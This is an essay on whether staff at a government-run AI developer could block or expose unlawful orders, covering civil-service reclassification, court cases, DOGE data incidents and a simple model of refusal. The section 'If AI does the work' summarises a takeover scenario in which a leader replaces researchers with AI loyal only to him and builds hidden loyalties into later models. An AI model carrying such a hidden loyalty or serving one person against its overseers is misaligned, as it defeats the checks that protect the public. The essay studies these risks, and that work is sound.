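Suppose the president had reclassified the engineer's job in February. If the engineer refuses the tax-records order in writing on March 4, the agency can send a dismissal letter the next morning. In OPM's sample letter, the agency may give "unacceptable performance or misconduct" as the reason. That reason also saves the agency money, because under the June order a reclassified employee whose written notice cites either one gets no severance pay.

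The engineer can then complain to the agency's general counsel, but cannot ask OSC to seek a stay and cannot get a hearing at the Board. If the Attorney General has approved the order, the general counsel's lawyers cannot officially conclude that it was illegal. Some of those lawyers may be in the same category as the engineer, since Bednar found many attorneys and human resources specialists on the June list.

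It is unclear whether a court would intervene. In *Service v. Dulles* (1957), the Supreme Court set aside the dismissal of a diplomat, John Service, because the State Department had broken its own regulations, even though Congress had let the secretary dismiss staff at his "absolute discretion." An engineer could make the same argument against an agency that ignored its rules on retaliation. But Congress has since passed the Civil Service Reform Act, and in *United States v. Fausto* (1988) the Court held that an excepted-service employee with no right of appeal under the act could not sue for back pay instead. The June order also states that it is not intended to create rights enforceable in court. A constitutional claim might survive, but retaliation for reporting a crime does not always violate the Constitution.

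On paper, reclassified staff can still refuse an unlawful order, because agencies must forbid fourteen practices, including punishing someone for such a refusal. But the same policy makes some kinds of refusal grounds for dismissal. Executive Order 14171 does not require staff to support the president personally, but they can be dismissed for failing to "faithfully implement administration policies to the best of their ability." The Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons* (2026) quotes another ground from the final rule, "subversion of presidential directives."

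An engineer who refuses the tax-records order is obeying section 6103 of the tax code, but a manager could call the refusal subversion, and the agency would decide who was right. The engineer would be in a weaker position refusing the order to remove the model's refusals on domestic surveillance requests, because that order is probably a lawful policy and the agency could apply the rule without a strained reading of it.

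Two other statutes may help a little if the engineer refuses the tax-records order. One forbids punishing an employee for complaining to an inspector general, and the Lloyd-La Follette Act of 1912 forbids interference with employees' right to give information to Congress. Neither gives a dismissed employee a clear way to get the job back, but they are good reasons to report the order to an inspector general and a congressional committee before refusing it, or at least on the same day.

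Reclassification can affect an engineer's case even if the engineer's own job stays out of the category. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) reports that the administration has reclassified the Board's attorney-advisers, who draft its decisions. The Partnership for Public Service also found postings in the category for auditors and for staff who answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, through which journalists and the public obtain government records. A reclassified auditor who reported that the developer's logs were missing could be fired for it, with only the agency's own rules for protection.

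### Which AI staff the president could move

OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said that 97 percent of the positions on the June list were senior ones, at GS-15 or above. When Bednar sorted the list by job title, the most common words were managerial ones such as "supervisory" and "director," and many of the jobs involved purchasing, budgets or personnel rather than public policy. It was unclear from the list what policy role, if any, the scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had. A title on the list does not mean that everyone with that title was reclassified, since the Justice Department alone employs more lawyers than the order reclassified in total.

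An engineer's risk of reclassification would depend partly on which agency housed the developer. The Office of Management and Budget, which has 518 employees, listed 137 positions for reclassification, while the Agriculture Department listed 81 in a workforce of more than 74,000. The Defense Department, a likely home for an AI project, listed more than any other agency, with over 1,600 according to FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career*.

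Judging by the June list, the president would probably reclassify the developer's evaluations lead, who runs the tests of what a model can do and what harm it might cause, but not junior engineers. OPM's criteria are much broader. The Congressional Research Service notes that they cover jobs that involve "viewing, circulating, or otherwise working with" unpublished policy proposals. Read literally, the criteria could cover an assistant who formats a draft regulation.

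The State Department's review shows how an agency might apply such criteria. The department's human resources staff use a short questionnaire about each job. The table contains four of the questions, with foreign policy changed to AI policy, and possible answers for two people at a government AI developer.

| Does the person... | Evaluations lead | Junior post-training engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Draft documents that contain policy recommendations? | Yes, on whether to release each model | Usually not |
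| Develop or review unpublished orders, regulations or policy memos? | Yes, including draft rules on how agencies may use AI | Sometimes, such as a draft policy on which requests the model should refuse |
| Represent the agency before Congress, the Office of Management and Budget or foreign governments? | Often | No |
| Have authority to commit the agency to policy decisions? | Perhaps, if no model can go out without this person's approval | No |

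A State Department employee said it was unclear how many "yes" answers would lead to reclassification. The junior engineer might have one. An aggressive agency could also argue that deciding what a government model will refuse to do is itself policy-making. That argument has some merit, because if a million officials use the model, a change to its refusals may affect the public more than many regulations do.

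In machine learning, a "policy" is the rule by which a trained system chooses its actions, so a job description for post-training work may mention "policy optimization" several times. A hurried reviewer with thousands of job descriptions to sort might mistake the term for a sign that the job influences government policy.

A newly created developer would be especially exposed because its leaders would be filling every job for the first time. The Partnership for Public Service found no specific qualifications that agencies must apply when they create new Schedule Policy/Career positions. A new hire can check the SF-50 for the code YEE, which Kupor's instructions assign to new appointments to the schedule. But an engineer may already have left a private company by then, so it would be better to read the posting closely and ask about the job's classification before accepting.

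The threat of dismissal could affect the evaluations lead even if nobody carried it out. An anonymous State Department employee told Government Executive that someone in a job like that would "more carefully tailor" what they say. This is only one person's prediction, but an evaluations lead who softened a warning about a dangerous model would break no rule and leave no evidence of pressure.

### The administration's case and its critics

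The administration mainly argues that voters elect a president to carry out a program, so the officials who shape policy should answer to that president. The president concluded that "policy resistance is a significant problem," according to the final rule as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* (2026). This worry is reasonable, because a career official who dislikes a lawful policy can delay it for months without openly refusing, and a manager may find that hard to prove.

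Critics answer that the president already controls these officials through their superiors. Baker and colleagues make this point about officers who work under a superior, since the superior can overrule their decisions. Fisk, Rosenblum and Shaw argue in their Federal Circuit brief, *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Scholars* (2026), that the presidents who introduced civil service protections expected a professional workforce to make them more effective, and that it did. Neither point fully addresses quiet delay, because a superior cannot overrule a decision they don't know about.

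The administration also says that agencies cannot get rid of bad employees. The June order cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believed they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter for seriously poor performance. In another survey, two-thirds of senior executives said their agencies rarely or never reassigned or dismissed underperforming managers.

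Those numbers are bad, even if they measure what managers believe and not what happens when they try. But the first two cover federal supervisors generally, and the order does not affect most of their subordinates. If the procedures are too slow, reclassifying a small group of mostly senior staff leaves them too slow for everyone else. The Partnership for Public Service says that at-will employment does little for performance, increases the risk of political firings and puts off applicants. It adds that people hired into the new category typically cannot get recruitment incentives or help with student loans. That would hurt a government AI developer competing with private companies for engineers, although the June order tells agencies to set aside a separate bonus pool for staff in the category.

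Critics worry most about political dismissals. Skye Perryman, who leads the legal group Democracy Forward, said in Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) that the final rule "opens the door to politically motivated firings and hirings." The administration replies that the rule explicitly forbids patronage, political discrimination and loyalty tests, and that OPM will review how agencies use it.

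OPM's recent record makes that assurance harder to accept. It had introduced a hiring essay question asking applicants to pick one of Trump's executive orders and explain how they would advance it. In September 2026 a judge blocked the question for federal jobs nationwide because it probably violated the First Amendment, according to AFGE (2026), the union that brought the case. OPM then replaced the question. The question was unrelated to Schedule Policy/Career, but OPM is also the agency now promising to enforce the ban on loyalty tests.

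The accountability argument is strongest for someone like the evaluations lead, whose recommendations can decide whether the government releases a model. It is a much weaker reason for taking retaliation cases away from OSC. A president could have a quick and easy way to dismiss an evaluations lead for poor work while an outside body kept the power to investigate whether the real reason was that the lead had reported a crime.

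### The lawsuits against Schedule Policy/Career

Three lawsuits challenge the category. Court records from October and November 2026 show no ruling in any of them on whether it is lawful.

The Government Accountability Project, which represents whistleblowers, and an association of active and retired federal employees are suing in Washington. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*, the government asked the judge to dismiss the case in August, and the two sides finished their main written arguments on that request on November 6. The plaintiffs also asked to submit statements from seven affected members under pseudonyms, which the government opposed.

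The National Treasury Employees Union has a separate case in the same court, which the government moved to dismiss on October 7, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump*. A third case, in Maryland, combines the claims of a group for environmental whistleblowers and several unions, and has moved more slowly. The plaintiffs asked in March for permission to file a new complaint, and the docket showed no decision by mid-October, according to the Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump*.

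The main dispute is what Congress meant by jobs of a "policy-making" character. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for the Government Accountability Project and its co-plaintiff, argues that Congress wrote the exclusion for political appointees, who change with each president. Trump's orders apply the exclusion to jobs "not normally subject to change as a result of a Presidential transition," which on this reading are the jobs Congress meant to protect. The government can answer that the statute describes the work and does not mention political appointment.

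Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which should help the plaintiffs. But the Supreme Court based that rule on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make regulations, and the president is not an agency under that act. The Congressional Research Service therefore considers it uncertain how the rule applies to a president's reading of a statute in an executive order.

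The same problem affects a second argument, that the president may take jobs out of the competitive service only when this is "necessary" and "conditions of good administration" warrant it. In *NTEU v. Horner*, a federal appeals court rejected an earlier reclassification because OPM had not supported its claim that writing new hiring exams would cost too much. This time the president made the final decision on which jobs to reclassify, and a court may not be able to demand the same kind of explanation from him.

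The plaintiffs argue that career staff have a kind of property in a job they can lose only for cause, so the Constitution bars the government from taking away that security without notice and a hearing. Bednar considers this argument serious. He also criticizes OPM for ignoring or misrepresenting many of the more than 40,000 public comments on its rule, 94 percent of which opposed it. Still, he expects the plaintiffs to have a harder time at the Supreme Court than in the lower courts.

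An engineer who receives an unlawful order cannot wait for the courts to decide whether the reclassification is valid, and should assume that it is. If the agency dismisses them, filing a complaint with the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) would still be sensible. OSC would probably reject it, but the filing might help if a court later ruled that the president never had the power to reclassify the job.

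### Dismissals under Article II of the Constitution

The administration has also dismissed some career staff by citing Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president the executive power, without relying on Schedule Policy/Career or any other civil service law. The Merit Systems Protection Board accepted this reasoning in March 2026 in the case of two immigration judges, but several federal trial judges have been more skeptical.

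Maurene Comey, a former federal prosecutor in New York, alleges in *Comey v. DOJ* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2026) that the government fired her because her father is former FBI director James Comey or because of her supposed political views. The government argued that she had to go to the Board first, but Judge Jesse Furman disagreed in April. According to CBS News, he reasoned that the dismissal fell outside the system Congress had set up for civil service disputes because the government had relied only on the Constitution. SDNY Blog's *Judge Furman* quotes him as saying that Article II removals of career staff "were not a thing" in 1978, which is why Congress had not provided for them.

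In October, Furman ruled that such firings violate the separation of powers and civil service law. He wrote that accepting the government's theory would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system" (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*).

Judge Michael Nachmanoff in Virginia had reached a similar result in July. Mary Comans was the chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, with about 450 staff and a budget of roughly $45 billion, until the government fired her in February 2025. When she went to the Board, the government argued that it had no power over an Article II dismissal. When she sued instead, the government argued that her case belonged before the Board. Nachmanoff rejected this reversal. He also held that Congress may limit the dismissal of "inferior officers," relying on *United States v. Perkins* (1886), in which the Supreme Court had protected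 a naval cadet engineer.

Whether the Supreme Court overrules *Perkins* matters for anyone with real authority over a government model. Baker and colleagues think Comans probably was an inferior officer, though Nachmanoff doubted it, because regulations let her approve certain disaster costs, not because of her rank or the size of her staff. By that test, an evaluations lead who only advises on releases would be an ordinary employee. A regulation that barred the developer from releasing any model without the lead's approval would be meant to give the lead more power, but it would probably also make them an officer. If the Court overruled *Perkins*, the president might then be able to fire the lead at will.

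For now, someone dismissed under Article II may be in a better position than someone dismissed from Schedule Policy/Career. Comey and Comans both got their cases before a federal judge because the government had relied on the Constitution alone. An agency that dismissed a reclassified engineer under the new rules would rely on a statute that appears to leave the engineer without any outside tribunal. An administration could therefore punish a refusal more quietly if it reclassified the job first.

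## Whether staff could stop misuse of a government-run model

Staff can block an unlawful order, delay it, or expose it to someone outside the chain of command. In the tax-records case, blocking would mean that nobody ever produces the ranking of critics for officials. Delay might mean that officials get it in May instead of March. Exposure might mean that a congressional committee learns about the ranking after officials have begun to use it.

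People are presumably more willing to refuse orders or report misuse when they expect to keep their jobs, so legal protection should help. But even a fully protected engineer might fail to stop the work, because a manager can give it to someone else.

### A simple model of refusal and exposure

Suppose n people at the developer have the skill and access to carry out an order, and one willing person is enough. If each independently refuses with probability q, the chance that all of them refuse is qⁿ. If each independently reports the order with probability r, the chance that at least one person reports it is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

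The table uses q = 0.8 and r = 0.1 as illustrative values, since nobody has measured either number for AI engineers. The last column also assumes that a person's decision to report is independent of their decision to refuse.

| People who could do the work | All of them refuse | At least one reports | Someone does the work and nobody reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 51% | 27% | 36% |
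| 10 | 11% | 65% | 31% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 96% | 4% |

As the group grows, staff become less likely to block the work and more likely to expose it. An official who worries about leaks will tell as few people as possible, which makes each refusal more likely to stop the work. Asking more people reduces that risk, but each of them is another possible witness. With these inputs, the official's chance of getting the work done in secret peaks at about 40 percent, when five people could do it.

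Staff often cannot do one another's jobs, though the formula assumes they can. The tax-records order needs an officer to release the data, an engineer to train the model and a cluster operator to switch off the logs. If only one person can do each job, all three must agree, and the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.2³, or 99 percent. If three people can do each job, the chance that the order fails drops to 88 percent, and with ten it drops to 29 percent. A developer that divides access among different people is therefore much harder to misuse than one that gives the same access to many. This protection lasts only while officials cannot give all three permissions to one person.

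Colleagues also influence one another, which makes their decisions more alike. This raises the chance of blocking misuse, which requires everyone to refuse, and lowers the chance of exposing it, which requires only one person to report. Suppose that q is 0.95 half the time, when the mood in the office favors refusal, and 0.65 the other half. The average is still 0.8, but the chance that all ten people refuse rises from 11 to 31 percent. If r is 0.18 half the time and 0.02 the other half, the chance that at least one of the ten reports falls from 65 to 52 percent.

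An official who can dismiss people can try more than ten. If the supply of replacements is unlimited and each person refuses with probability q = 0.8, the official will meet four refusals, on average, before finding someone willing. If replacing and briefing each person takes a week, that delays the work by about four weeks. The real delay would probably be shorter, because officials would start with the person they thought most likely to agree, and because people who have just seen a colleague dismissed may be less inclined to refuse.

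Secrecy can weaken the staff's ability to stop misuse more than either a large or a small team size does. Suppose that ten people work on a project but only three know its purpose. The other seven have no reason to refuse, so the official has plenty of willing workers, but only three people could report the order. If each person who knows the purpose has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting the order, the chance that someone does is 27 percent, compared with 65 percent if all ten knew.

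### What American troops say they would do

The best available numbers on willingness to refuse come from soldiers. The Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops between June 13 and June 30, 2025. The researchers reported in Talking Points Memo (*Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They’re Aware of Their Duty*) that 9 percent said they would "obey any order," 9 percent did not know and 2 percent would not comment. The remaining 80 percent recognized some duty to disobey.

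That figure is not a reliable estimate of q, though it happens to match the q in the table, because the question was about unlawful orders in general. Among troops whose first question was about an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69 percent said they would obey. Between a third and a half of the troops said they would disobey orders to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or bomb a city. If q were 0.4, a group of three would all refuse only 6 percent of the time, and a group of ten almost never would.

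The troops' answers also depended on what they had just been asked or told. Among those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey, 56 percent said they would obey the order to bomb the city, 13 points fewer than among those who had not. A reminder that shooting civilians violates international law raised willingness to disobey by 8 points. This suggests that pointing colleagues to the relevant statute could change what they do, although an effect on survey answers may not carry over to a real order.

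Charli Carpenter, the lab's director, called it "a murkier question" whether troops would really disobey, according to UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. A respondent risks nothing by telling a researcher they would refuse. Some respondents also imagined avoiding a confrontation by asking questions, creating diversions or "becoming violently ill." These tactics would delay an order but not necessarily block it.

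The results are also hard to apply to AI engineers. The survey's examples involved obvious violence, while an unlawful order to an engineer may look like any other request to adjust a model. On the other hand, a civilian engineer does not face a court-martial and has not been trained to obey.

### South Korea, December 2024

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea, and soldiers entered the National Assembly building in Seoul. The constitution requires a president to end martial law if a majority of the legislature demands it. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to demand its end. Yoon lifted martial law before dawn.

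Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command later testified that his commander had ordered him to have lawmakers pulled out of the building. Cho said he asked for the order to be reconsidered and told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* concludes that refusals by various commanders "probably prevented a greater catastrophe."

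That seems right, though the commanders were not the only obstacle. Protesters and legislative staff physically blocked the soldiers, and the lawmakers had to get into the chamber, some by climbing a fence. The officers' delay of a few hours was also enough to help block the plan, because the president lost his legal basis once the lawmakers had voted.

An engineer at a government AI developer would rarely have such a deadline to wait for. If the engineer delayed the tax-records work by a month, no vote would automatically end the project. A delay would be more useful if a court hearing or a change of government were close.

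### Treasury, the labor board and Social Security in 2025

Three American cases are closer to the work of an AI developer because they concern computer access, logs and personal data. All three involve DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led at the time.

David Lebryk, a career official with more than 35 years at the Treasury, was acting secretary when the new administration took office. As Polantz and Mattingly report in *Musk associates sought to use critical Treasury payment system*, political appointees asked him on January 24, 2025, to use the Treasury's own system to halt payments by the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID). Lebryk replied that he did not believe the department had "the legal authority to stop an authorized payment certified by an agency." He suggested that the State Department, which oversaw USAID, review the payments and withdraw them itself. Tom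 Krause, the senior DOGE official at the Treasury, answered that Lebryk might be personally liable if he did not comply. Lebryk announced his departure a week after the January 24 request.

*Affidavit of Vona Robinson* (Robinson, 2025), a sworn statement by a career official who oversees federal payments, describes what happened next. The Treasury at first planned to flag USAID payments for the State Department. On January 27 it learned that the State Department would check the payments before they reached the Treasury, which was close to what Lebryk had proposed. On January 31 the payments office received instructions to copy files from four accounts at other agencies for the State Department to review. Four payment files for refugee aid were delayed from the morning of February 7 until 2 p.m. and then went through. On February 10 a different agency withdrew one of its payments. Robinson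 knew of no properly certified payment that the Treasury had failed to make because of DOGE's work.

Robinson wrote the statement to support the government's side in a lawsuit, and it covers only the period up to February 11. If it is accurate, the Treasury did not do what Lebryk had called unlawful. It is unclear how much his objection contributed to that, because the State Department may have preferred to check the payments anyway. The administration still froze the aid through the State Department, under the president's order. DOGE staff also obtained some access to the payment systems within days of reports that civil servants were resisting, according to CBPP's *“DOGE” Access to Treasury Payment Systems Raises Serious Risks*.

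The exchange became public because someone described the emails to CNN. Until then, Treasury officials had given Congress a different impression. Fortune (2025) reported that DOGE had sought access to stop money from reaching USAID, contrary to assurances in a letter to lawmakers.

Daniel Berulis helped run the computer systems of the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. In a sworn declaration attached to Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025), he says that a manager called on March 3, 2025, with instructions for him and his colleagues to give DOGE staff accounts with almost unlimited permissions, keep no record of creating the accounts, and not resist. Staff suggested the more limited accounts that auditors normally use, but their superiors would not discuss it.

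Over the following days, Berulis found gaps in the logs, monitoring tools that someone had switched off, and about 10 gigabytes of data leaving the agency's case system. The official in charge of security decided to report a possible breach to US-CERT, the government team that responds to such incidents. Berulis says that instructions came in early April to drop the report. While he was preparing his own disclosure, someone taped a threatening note to his front door, along with drone photographs of him walking in his neighborhood. On April 14 his lawyers sent the disclosure to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) and the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee.

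The labor board denied a breach, according to NPR's *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025). Its officials later told Congress's auditors that DOGE first contacted the agency on April 15, six weeks after the visit Berulis describes. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) found no sign that DOGE staff had logged in between April 16 and July 25, 2025, but it did not examine March because the agency's inspector general was already investigating the allegations. The labor board had also deleted the DOGE accounts in August 2025, so the auditors could not check their permissions. The inspector general's investigation was still open in July 2026, according to beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026).

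If Berulis is right, the data had left before anyone understood what was happening, so his report exposed the act but did not block or delay it. He did not claim proof, and wrote that the missing logs made it impossible to establish exactly what data had left and that others should investigate. In the tax-records case, staff who refused to switch off the logs might therefore help a later investigation even if the training went ahead.

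His internal complaints did lead the agency's technology chief to set up a weekly meeting on insider threats, and they led staff to close a public access point and buy better monitoring tools. These changes would make similar misuse easier to detect.

Charles Borges became chief data officer of the Social Security Administration in late January 2025. In August he filed a whistleblower complaint alleging that DOGE staff had copied the records of more than 300 million people to a cloud server without proper oversight. The agency denied the allegation. He resigned a few days later, calling it involuntary, according to The Jackpot's *Social Security Data Chief Resigns After Whistleblower Complaint Over DOGE Data Access*.

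Less than five months after the complaint, the government conceded part of it. In a court filing of January 16, 2026, it acknowledged that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data without the knowledge of agency officials, according to *Trump administration admits DOGE accessed personal Social Security data* (2026), from Rep. Larson's office. Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026) reports that the filing corrected earlier testimony, but that the agency still could not verify the extent of the violations.

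Borges said the filing confirmed two of his three allegations, the improper access and the breach of a court order. The allegation about the cloud copy remained neither confirmed nor refuted, according to NCPSSM's *Social Security Administration whistleblower Chuck Borges on PBS NewsHour*. The government made its admission in a lawsuit already under way, so the information might have become public without him. In July 2026 two Democratic senators were still demanding answers from the agency because they considered its responses inadequate, according to FedScoop's *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’* (2026).

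Borges reported copying that, by his account, had already happened, so he could expose it but not prevent it. He and Lebryk both left their posts, after which they could no longer observe what happened or refuse to take part.

Three cases are too few to estimate how often staff succeed. All three became public, which makes exposure look more common than it is. But public cases can also leave out successes, because an official who expects a leak may never give the order, and nobody outside the official's circle would know that staff had prevented it.

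### How quickly exposure leads to action

The case over DOGE's access to personnel records shows how long a court can take to reach a final judgment. The Office of Personnel Management began sharing records on tens of millions of current, former and would-be federal employees with DOGE in January 2025. On October 20, 2026, Judge Denise Cote ruled in New York that the sharing had violated the Privacy Act's restrictions on disclosing personal records and its requirement that agencies keep them secure.

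Twenty-one months later, many DOGE staff had left the government and OPM had withdrawn their access, according to *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group on the plaintiffs' side. The judge postponed a decision on the remedy. The plaintiffs still want the government to delete any copies that DOGE staff may have kept, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026).

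An engineer with the tax records could fine-tune a model on them and produce the ranking within days. By the time a court ordered the agency to delete the model 21 months later, officials would have had time to use the ranking, and someone might have copied the model.

Courts can act much faster through temporary orders. A judge blocked DOGE's access to Social Security data in March 2025, about two months into the administration, but the Supreme Court later lifted the block. It helped the plaintiffs that DOGE's activities were in the news every day. People whose tax records had gone into a secret model would not know they had grounds to sue until someone told them.

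Congress's auditors were no quicker than the court. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) was published on September 29, after DOGE's temporary organization had closed in July. It found that Congress and the public lacked assurance that several agencies had protected their systems and data. DiMolfetta's *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (2026) reports that GAO reviewed six agencies and could not establish the extent of DOGE's access, and that two of the agencies disputed GAO's authority to investigate.

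Even slow exposure can prevent harm if the misuse is ongoing. If officials would otherwise use a model to search for protesters every day for four years, a report that ended the practice after six months would prevent most of the searches. A late report would do less about the ranking of critics, because much of the harm follows from producing it once. To prevent that kind of harm, staff would have to block the work or delay it long enough for a court to step in.

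### If AI does the work

The argument so far rests on the assumption that misuse needs people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that it may stop needing them. Even dictators have depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who sometimes refuse. A leader who could replace them with AI systems loyal only to that leader would no longer need their consent.

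The report imagines a government project in 2030 whose head gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He then has those systems build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later model, including those the military uses. No employees are involved in this work, so none can refuse to do it or report it.

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that its scenarios required AI far more capable than any that existed then. For software work, much of that gap has since closed. AI agents can now do most of the technical work in the tax-records order, such as cleaning the data, writing the training code, running the fine-tuning and checking the results. One person with moderate skills could supervise them, so if all ten engineers refused, the official might no longer need to find another engineer to do the work.

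There would also be fewer witnesses. With the same r as before, the chance that at least one person reported the order would fall from 65 to 19 percent if two people knew about it instead of ten.

People still control several things that the AI agents would need:

- **Access to the model and the data.** An agent cannot fine-tune a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) it has no permission to change. It also cannot train on tax records that the Internal Revenue Service has not released. Someone has to grant those permissions, and that person can refuse. But this check depends on rules and not on any limit to what AI can do. An official with enough authority could give an agent the permissions or dismiss the person who withheld them.
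- **Infrastructure.** Technicians keep the chips, power and cooling running. They could shut down a cluster, but they usually cannot tell what a model is doing, and a shutdown would stop every lawful use along with the unlawful one.
- **Scarce expertise.** Building the next frontier model still takes specialists who can decide what to try and work out why a training run has failed. Their departure could set a developer back badly. It would not stop officials from misusing a model that already exists, because fine-tuning takes much less skill than building a model from scratch.

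Specialists have more influence over a government's future models than over its current one. Forethought suggests in a newer article that machine-learning researchers should organize while they still have bargaining power, and agree in advance on uses they will not support. A credible threat that half the research team would leave might deter an official who cares about staying ahead of China, but it would matter less to one who only wanted a ranking of critics before an election.

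Automation can remove people from a process even when it involves no advanced AI. At the Treasury, career staff at first searched for the relevant payment files by hand, and each of them could notice something odd and object. Robinson says that Marko Elez, a DOGE employee, later helped automate the review.

An AI agent might refuse to rank people from stolen tax records, since developers train their models to decline some harmful requests. Forethought favors going further and training government systems to follow the law, not merely instructions. But this safeguard works only if people and rules protect it. Carrying out the order to remove the model's refusals on surveillance requests would eliminate it for those requests. According to *AI-Enabled Coups*, AI company employees already had access to "helpful-only" versions of models, which have few safety restrictions. If a government developer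 kept such a version, officials might not need to order the refusals removed, because one person could grant them access to it.

AI agents can also make misuse easier to detect. Forethought points out that they often write out their reasoning and automatically create records, which other systems can search for signs of wrongdoing. A human engineer who complies leaves far fewer records. This advantage disappears if someone switches off the logs, so whoever controls logging may become more important as the number of engineers falls.

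On present evidence, Forethought is right that governments are coming to need fewer people, but they could not yet do without people altogether. An official might already need the cooperation of very few people for a single act of misuse, and most of them would be administrators who control access, not researchers.

### Whether staff should be able to stop elected officials

If voters choose a president who promises to use AI aggressively, and staff at the government's AI developer refuse to help, a few unelected technical experts will have overruled the electorate. Staff might also be unrepresentative of the country in their politics, education and views on AI. A high q looks like a safeguard when an order is unlawful, but like obstruction when staff merely dislike a lawful order.

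The usual reply is that refusing to break the law is different from resisting a policy, a distinction the right-to-disobey provision also makes. Congress, which is also elected, passed the statute that protects tax records. An engineer who follows that statute carries out a democratic decision, and the president can ask Congress to change the statute.

Lebryk's conduct illustrates the difference. He said that the Treasury lacked the authority to stop the foreign aid payments and named the department that could review them, but he did not argue that the United States should keep making them. The president's policy went ahead, carried out by officials who had a better claim to do so.

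This reply works well for the tax-records order but less well when the law is unclear. Staff may sincerely mistake their policy preferences for legal conclusions, and officials can make the same mistake. CBPP notes that Musk accused the civil servants who ran the payment system of criminally enabling fraudulent payments. Both sides in such a dispute believe they are defending the law. Until a court decides, there is a good case for following the accountable official's reading, unless the act would do serious and irreversible harm.

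An order to remove the model's refusals on domestic surveillance requests is a hard case because elected officials are entitled to decide how far a government model should assist with lawful surveillance. An engineer who refused because they expected abuse would be putting their own prediction ahead of the officials' judgment. The prediction might be correct, but letting every engineer act on such predictions would give a great deal of power to whoever had permission to change the model.

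Even careful staff will sometimes refuse lawful orders by mistake. Suppose an order needs three people, none of whom can be replaced, and each wrongly refuses 5 percent of lawful orders. About 14 percent of lawful orders would then stall. Dividing access made the unlawful order easy to block, but it also makes lawful work less reliable, so a developer would need a quick way to settle disagreements about the law.

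Forethought's newer article goes beyond the legal argument, saying that government accountability partly depends on officials and soldiers who refuse or "slow-roll" orders that are clearly unlawful or undemocratic. "Undemocratic" is a much looser standard than "unlawful," and people disagree about what it covers. Quiet delay is also harder to justify than open refusal, because it hides the disagreement from whoever gave the order.

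Reporting misuse is easier to reconcile with democracy than refusing orders. An engineer who tells a congressional committee about the surveillance model does not prevent the president from using it. The president can still defend the program, and members of Congress, whom voters also elected, can decide whether to investigate it, cut off its funding or let it continue.

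## Writing stronger protections into law

A statute creating a government AI developer could settle its staff's rights before the developer hired anyone. Congress might have little time to consider those rights. Forethought expects lawmakers to design such a project in response to a crisis, when existing plans have an advantage, so it wants someone to write a good template beforehand. If the template left out whistleblowing, ordinary employment law would apply, and engineers doing the same work would have different rights.

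### Who the statute covers

The safest clause would protect everyone who works on the developer's models or the systems that run them, regardless of employer. It should also bar the president from removing the protection by reclassifying a job or designating a team as an intelligence unit. Otherwise, officials could give a legally doubtful task to whoever had the least protection.

Congress could strengthen these protections without making staff hard to dismiss for poor work. Government corporations are already exempt from most of the rules on prohibited personnel practices, but not from those on whistleblowing and unlawful orders. Congress could treat reclassified staff the same way. The president could then dismiss an evaluations lead quickly, but the lead could still ask an outside body to examine whether the real reason was a report of misuse.

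The Saving the Civil Service Act, a bill now before Congress, goes further. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would limit the executive branch's power to reclassify civil service jobs. But it would undo one of President Trump's main personnel policies, so he would probably veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The bill lapses if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, though members of the next Congress could reintroduce it.

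The Congressional Research Service also lists smaller steps. Congress could define "policy-making," require the president to justify reclassifying a job, or forbid agencies to spend money on reclassification. A spending ban may be the easiest to pass because it can go into a funding bill that the president needs, but Congress usually has to renew such bans every year. A definition would last longer. It could exclude training, testing and operating a model, but lawyers would still argue over whether deciding what the model refuses to do counts as policy-making.

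The Senate passed the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act without objection on May 21, 2026, but the House does not appear to have voted on it. The text, which congress.wiki (2026) reproduces from the Congressional Record, would protect contractors' employees who refuse an order to break a law, rule or regulation. It would also deny federal officials any authority to ask a company for a reprisal, which would close the present loophole for dismissals that the government demands. These protections appear to extend to the intelligence agencies' contractors.

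However, the law that the order would break must be "related to" a contract, subcontract or grant. An engineer told to train on tax records could probably meet this condition, because contracts involving tax data normally include confidentiality terms. A cluster operator told to switch off the logs might not meet it, because the contract might not cover logging. A statute for an AI developer could omit the condition.

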